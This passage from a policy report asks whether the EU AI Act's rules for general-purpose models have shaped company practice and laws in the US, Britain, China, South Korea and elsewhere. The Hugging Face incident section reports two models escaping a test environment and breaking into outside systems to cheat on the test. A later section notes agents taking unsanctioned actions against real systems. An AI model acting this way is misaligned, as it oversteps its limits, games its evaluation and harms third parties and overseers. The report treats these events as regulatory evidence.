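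A company has an interest in presenting compliance as something it was already doing, but the Preparedness Framework predates the Code, and the account gives no example of a safeguard OpenAI introduced worldwide because of the EU. On this evidence, the Code has changed how OpenAI documents and organises its safety work more than it has changed the safeguards themselves.

The account also doesn't mention a separate model for Europe or a delayed European release, but this is weak evidence that there was neither, because OpenAI had no reason to advertise them to European readers. The governance framework is better evidence. It gives OpenAI's American and Irish companies separate legal responsibilities but describes one set of risk tiers and tests. This suggests that OpenAI planned to comply without building a second model, though it doesn't rule out releasing a model later in Europe or changing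 the filters there.

Companies have made separate European versions of their products under other EU laws. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, says that some American firms redesigned only their European services in response to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This precedent is more relevant to a chatbot's filters and notices than to the underlying model.

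### Companies that cite the AI Act

Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that the Thomson Reuters Foundation collected data on a much larger group, 2,973 companies worldwide, and found that 13% had a formal framework for governing AI. Of the companies with a framework, 53% referred to the AI Act, and 47% of those that referred to it were headquartered outside the EU.

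The last percentage represents a small number of companies. About 386 companies had a framework, some 205 of them cited the Act, and around 96 of those, or about 3% of the sample, were from outside the EU. American companies made up 35% of the non-EU group, or roughly 34 companies.

Hajdari's article opens by claiming that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. The figure does not support this, because it reflects only where companies are headquartered, and the Act also covers foreign companies that supply AI systems to the EU, as Hajdari later explains. The Foundation found the effect concentrated where companies had the strongest market incentives to align with the Act, so many of the 96 may well have European customers and be subject to the law. Separating compliance from voluntary adoption would require data on where each company sells and which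 of its products follow the rules.

Even with those data, the study would be weak evidence about GPAI safety. It covers companies in all sectors, most of which presumably use AI without developing general-purpose models. The Act they cite also includes the high-risk rules and the bans on certain uses. Moreover, a reference to the Act in a governance document is little evidence of what a company does. Only 12.4% of the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. The Brussels Times piece welcomes the study as a sign of EU influence but concedes that mentioning the Act is not the real test.

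### Anthropic's watermark

Anthropic has announced that, to comply with the Act, future Claude models will watermark the text they generate. Readers will not be able to see the watermark, but Anthropic plans to offer a tool that detects it, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real*. Axios doesn't report whether the watermark will apply worldwide or only in some regions. Text watermarks usually work by slightly altering how a model chooses its words as it writes, and a company can switch such a method on in one region and off in another without training a second model.

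If Anthropic does use the watermark everywhere, that would be good evidence of a de facto effect of the AI Act, but not of its GPAI rules. The watermark responds to the Act's transparency rules for AI systems. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that these rules require providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. They took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

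The transparency rules have their own code of practice. More than 180 organisations were on its first list of signatories, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Meta, which refused to sign the GPAI Code, said publicly in July that it would adopt and develop transparency and watermarking tools. A company's cooperation on labelling therefore does not reliably indicate its attitude to the safety rules.

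### The first year and the AI Office's staff

All the framework versions compared above were published before August 2026, while the AI Office still could not impose fines. Any influence the Code had on them came from the legal duties and the prospect of enforcement. Any further effect from the threat of fines should appear in later versions.

The Office spent that first year working with companies. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that a task force of signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, first met on 30 January 2026. Its job was to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer, found the Office's approach in this period very cooperative. His account is first-hand, but his firm represents GPAI providers.

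The Office has few people for its new enforcement role. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 staff. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 145 staff in the whole Office, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that called on the Commission to use its powers early, argued that such a small staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Those companies also sell worldwide, so enforcement against them would have the best chance of affecting people outside Europe.

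### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, shortly before the Office's powers began, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. According to Stan, they did this to cheat on the test. The case involved two of the Code's compulsory risks, loss of control and cyberattacks, and OpenAI had signed the Code.

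高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Companies report serious cybersecurity breaches to the AI Office, not to members of Parliament, so OpenAI may still have met the Code's five-day deadline. If the Office also learned of the incident from the blog post, the reporting system failed to give European officials early warning in the kind of case it was designed for.

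The incident also makes it harder to attribute later changes to the Code. A developer that isolates its tests more strictly after July 2026 may be following the Code, but it may just as well be trying to avoid the same accident. American lawmakers responded with their own proposals, including a requirement that developers build in a way to shut models down.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under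 Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

In late August, Axios reported that the Office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct. The requests can give it information that the published frameworks leave out, such as whether a company carried out the assessments it describes. The requests are more likely to affect users outside Europe if the answers lead the Office to demand changes to a model, not just its paperwork.

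## Evidence from other governments: the United States, Britain, China and elsewhere

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI since the Code came out. California's SB 53 was the first, in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. These laws impose duties similar to those in the EU's stricter tier, so they are an obvious place to look for a de jure effect.

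### Three state laws beside the EU's rules

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a frontier safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state columns below draw on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

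| | EU rules | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (operations) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Published framework | Summary only, where needed (the Code) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (the Code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
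| Outside audit | No annual audit, but access for outside evaluators (the Code) | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 |

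The EU covers more models and can impose far larger fines, but the states require developers to publish more. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish its whole framework, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and to comply with it.

SB 53 also covers a narrower range of risks than the Code. It covers "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. These correspond to three of the Code's four compulsory risks. SB 53 omits the fourth, harmful manipulation, which legislators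 working from the Code would have had to leave out deliberately.

### Where the states got their content

SB 53 begins with the legislature's reasons for passing it. The legislature credits a working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom and the group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It also notes that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The stated reasons don't mention the EU. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

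*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release by the bill's author, Scott Wiener, traces the new transparency provisions to the same working group. It is dated 9 July 2025, one day before the Commission published the Code, so the provisions can't have come from the final Code, though they could have come from its earlier drafts. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

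California had also tried to regulate frontier models before. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. Both chambers passed it, but Newsom vetoed it. Legislators could therefore draw on SB 1047 for most of these ideas and on the companies' own frameworks for the rest.

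Other states then drew on California's law. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) credits it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. New York was already considering its own bill by then, so California influenced the amended version rather than the original. The link to Illinois is clearer. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) calls SB 315 "modeled after similar laws in California and New York", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely tracks their definitions, thresholds and structure. Such evidence would establish a de jure effect if the law had been modeled on the EU's rules, but it was modeled on California's.

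Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, governance frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting as duties found in both the American laws and parts of the AI Act. But companies had already promised versions of several of these at the Seoul summit, so the overlap doesn't show who copied whom. Illinois also requires an annual audit, which goes beyond both the Code and the other two state laws, and the EU may be able to learn from it if it works.

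One American bill relied explicitly on the EU's rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would protect a developer from liability for certain very serious harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice, so following the Code could have given a company legal protection in Illinois.

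The version of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows developers to comply through equivalent federal rules, but not foreign ones. The law that the governor signed in July 2026 was a separate bill. California's SB 53 has the same restriction for incident reports, so a company that has reported an incident to the EU's AI Office must still report it separately to California.

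EU practice could still influence these laws indirectly. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate international standards, and a state department must consider the thresholds in such standards when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. If the Code shaped an international standard, it could affect California law even if no legislator cited the Code.

### Federal policy and Amodei's proposal

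The United States had no binding federal law on frontier AI as of December 2026. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, Latham & Watkins reports. Moses adds that a Justice Department task force is targeting state AI laws, including California's.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, somewhat as the AI Office can restrict or withdraw them. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is less demanding than Article 55. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, whereas an EU provider must submit a Model Report but doesn't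 have to wait for permission. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. The Code requires neither prior approval nor government evaluators inside companies, so these ideas did not come from it.

Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. In this political climate, an American legislator who had borrowed from the EU would have good reason not to say so. SB 53's stated reasons do not mention the EU, but that is therefore only moderate evidence that its drafters borrowed nothing.

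The same difficulty arises with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, badges and the freedom to publish what they find. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei described was already binding in the EU, and that Amodei never mentions Europe in his post.

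Amodei's proposal resembles the EU's rules fairly loosely. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and the Code gives outside evaluators access to models, but neither requires a company to place evaluators among its own risk staff. Six days after Amodei's post, Newsom ordered California's agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification and "embedded auditors", as Moses reports. That order is closer to Amodei's proposal than to the Code, although the timing alone doesn't show that the proposal led to it.

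### The cost to American companies

Nagrath argues that the AI Act falls disproportionately on American companies. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the EU's threshold, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%, so Chinese companies can spend money on research that their American rivals must spend on compliance. Fines also depend on a company's entire turnover, which for Microsoft was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, although it projected only $13 billion a year from AI.

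The same rules apply to Mistral and DeepSeek when they sell in the EU, and even a neutral rule will put most of the costs on the companies with most of the sales. Much of the work companies do to comply also helps them meet American requirements. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, addresses both the Code and California's SB 53, so the EU's rules add less to its costs than they would if that law didn't exist.

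Nagrath's objection to fines based on worldwide turnover is stronger, but the 7% maximum Nagrath cites doesn't apply to the GPAI rules, which cap fines at 3%. For Microsoft, the lower cap reduces the theoretical maximum fine from about $19.7 billion to $8.5 billion, which is still well over half of its projected annual AI revenue.

### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, but no law requires developers to cooperate. It examines what models can do, attacks their safeguards and measures "human uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Schwab and colleagues note that companies choose which models to submit and that the Institute has no statutory mandate. It can publish a worrying result but can't make the developer change anything.

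The Institute's tests do find problems. In July 2026, it disclosed 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Under the EU's rules, the AI Office could demand changes to the model in response to such findings.

Britain has plenty of other AI policy. Schwab and colleagues counted 44 relevant provisions, 12 of them binding, but all 12 are in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the provider of a GPAI model. If there was any borrowing, the EU may have borrowed from Britain. Human uplift testing appears in only two of the documents they studied, the Code and the Institute's description of its own methods, and that description came out in 2024, a year before the Code.

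### China

Neither the timing nor the content of China's main rules on generative AI suggests that they came from the EU's GPAI rules. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. They apply only to services offered to the public in China and have no computing threshold. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

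China also has a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, two months before the first draft of the Code. It already covered loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, so its overlap with the Code on these risks isn't evidence of European influence. The committee issued a second version in September 2025 that could have drawn on the Code, but shared concern about such widely discussed risks would be weak evidence that it did.

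There is also little sign that the EU borrowed from China. Prović's account of the Code's sources includes no Chinese regulation. Chinese developers also seem to have less incentive than American ones to follow the EU's rules, judging by their smaller share of European chatbot traffic.

### Twenty jurisdictions

Outside the United States and China, the most systematic evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who mapped rules relevant to GPAI in the EU and 19 countries, including Japan, Canada, Kenya and Peru. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, with at least one in every jurisdiction except South Africa.

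Only 85 of these provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU (26) and Brazil (18) account for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Binding provisions are especially rare for evaluation, where the study found only six out of 136. It found no binding duty outside the EU for providers to report serious AI incidents, though it did not cover American laws such as SB 53.

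No other jurisdiction has adopted the EU's GPAI model category by name. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, define something similar, but they usually define "generative AI" by the text or images it produces, not by the range of tasks it can perform. Countries other than South Korea that have adopted one of the Act's classifications have adopted the high-risk one. The Act has thus had some influence on how other governments classify AI, but mostly through its high-risk classification, which is separate from the GPAI rules.

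The study is a limited test of EU influence. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, which makes the EU's coverage look especially complete. They also recorded what documents require, not what companies do. Japan has no binding provisions, but an expert they interviewed there said companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Counting only binding law can therefore understate how much pressure a government applies.

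### South Korea

South Korea comes closest to the EU's approach. Its AI Framework Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, and its implementing decree set duties for models based partly on how much computation was used to train them. According to Schwab and colleagues, only the EU and Korea of the twenty do this. Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its effects could be.

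The study is inconsistent about what Korea requires. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its chapter on evaluation lists Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding provision that applies to developers.

The Korean law supports the abstract. Under Article 30, companies should try to obtain verification and certification before offering "high-impact" AI, a category based on how a system is used. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) likewise reports that outside certification is optional. Although the provision is in a binding statute, it doesn't oblige a developer to have its model evaluated.

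Korea's firmer duty, in Article 32, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of AI systems above the computing threshold. A developer would struggle to do this well without testing its model, so in practice the duty may differ little from a requirement to evaluate models. The penalties differ much more from the EU's, with Korean fines capped at ₩30 million, or about €21,000.

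Korea is the best candidate for a de jure effect of the GPAI rules, since its parliament acted after the AI Act had entered into force and also used a computing threshold. But Korea's figure of 10^26 operations suggests American influence, because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used it. The Korean statute also predates the final Code. The EU may have helped make computing thresholds seem a reasonable basis for regulation, but that is a much weaker influence than having its rules copied.

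### Copies of the AI Act as a whole

CEPA found few imitators even for the AI Act as a whole. In an assessment that appears to date from 2025, it identified only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks, and pointed to two AI laws in Peru that echo the EU's. It cited scholars who attributed the lack of imitators to the Act's complexity and the EU's decision to legislate before international negotiations had produced common rules. CEPA itself added the high cost of complying before a product goes on sale.

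The later mapping gives little reason to revise this assessment. Schwab and colleagues heard from an expert on Canada who did not expect the country to adopt a general AI law, and Brazil's bill is still in committee. Peru's only provisions on GPAI are prohibitions, so the most prominent imitator CEPA identified has not copied the EU's duties on model developers.

The most direct evidence that another government has tried to copy the AI Act comes from Chile. One expert said the government's revised bill was closely modelled on the Act, but that academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill. Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted bills with binding duties for providers, but neither has passed.

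Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but this isn't a Brussels effect, because Norway adopts much EU law under the treaty that gives it access to the single market. An expert review in the mapping attributes Switzerland's lack of a general AI law to reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. If Swiss users already benefit from safeguards that companies introduce for EU customers, Switzerland has less reason to copy the rules. A strong de facto effect could therefore make a de jure effect less likely, whereas the usual expectation is that companies already complying with the EU's rules will accept similar laws at home.

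The Act can also affect companies through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines how it affects organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. A European customer may ask an African supplier for audit rights or evidence of testing even where the Act doesn't clearly apply to the supplier. Most of the paper's examples, such as credit scoring, concern AI systems rather than GPAI models, but they show how EU requirements can spread to countries that haven't copied them into law.
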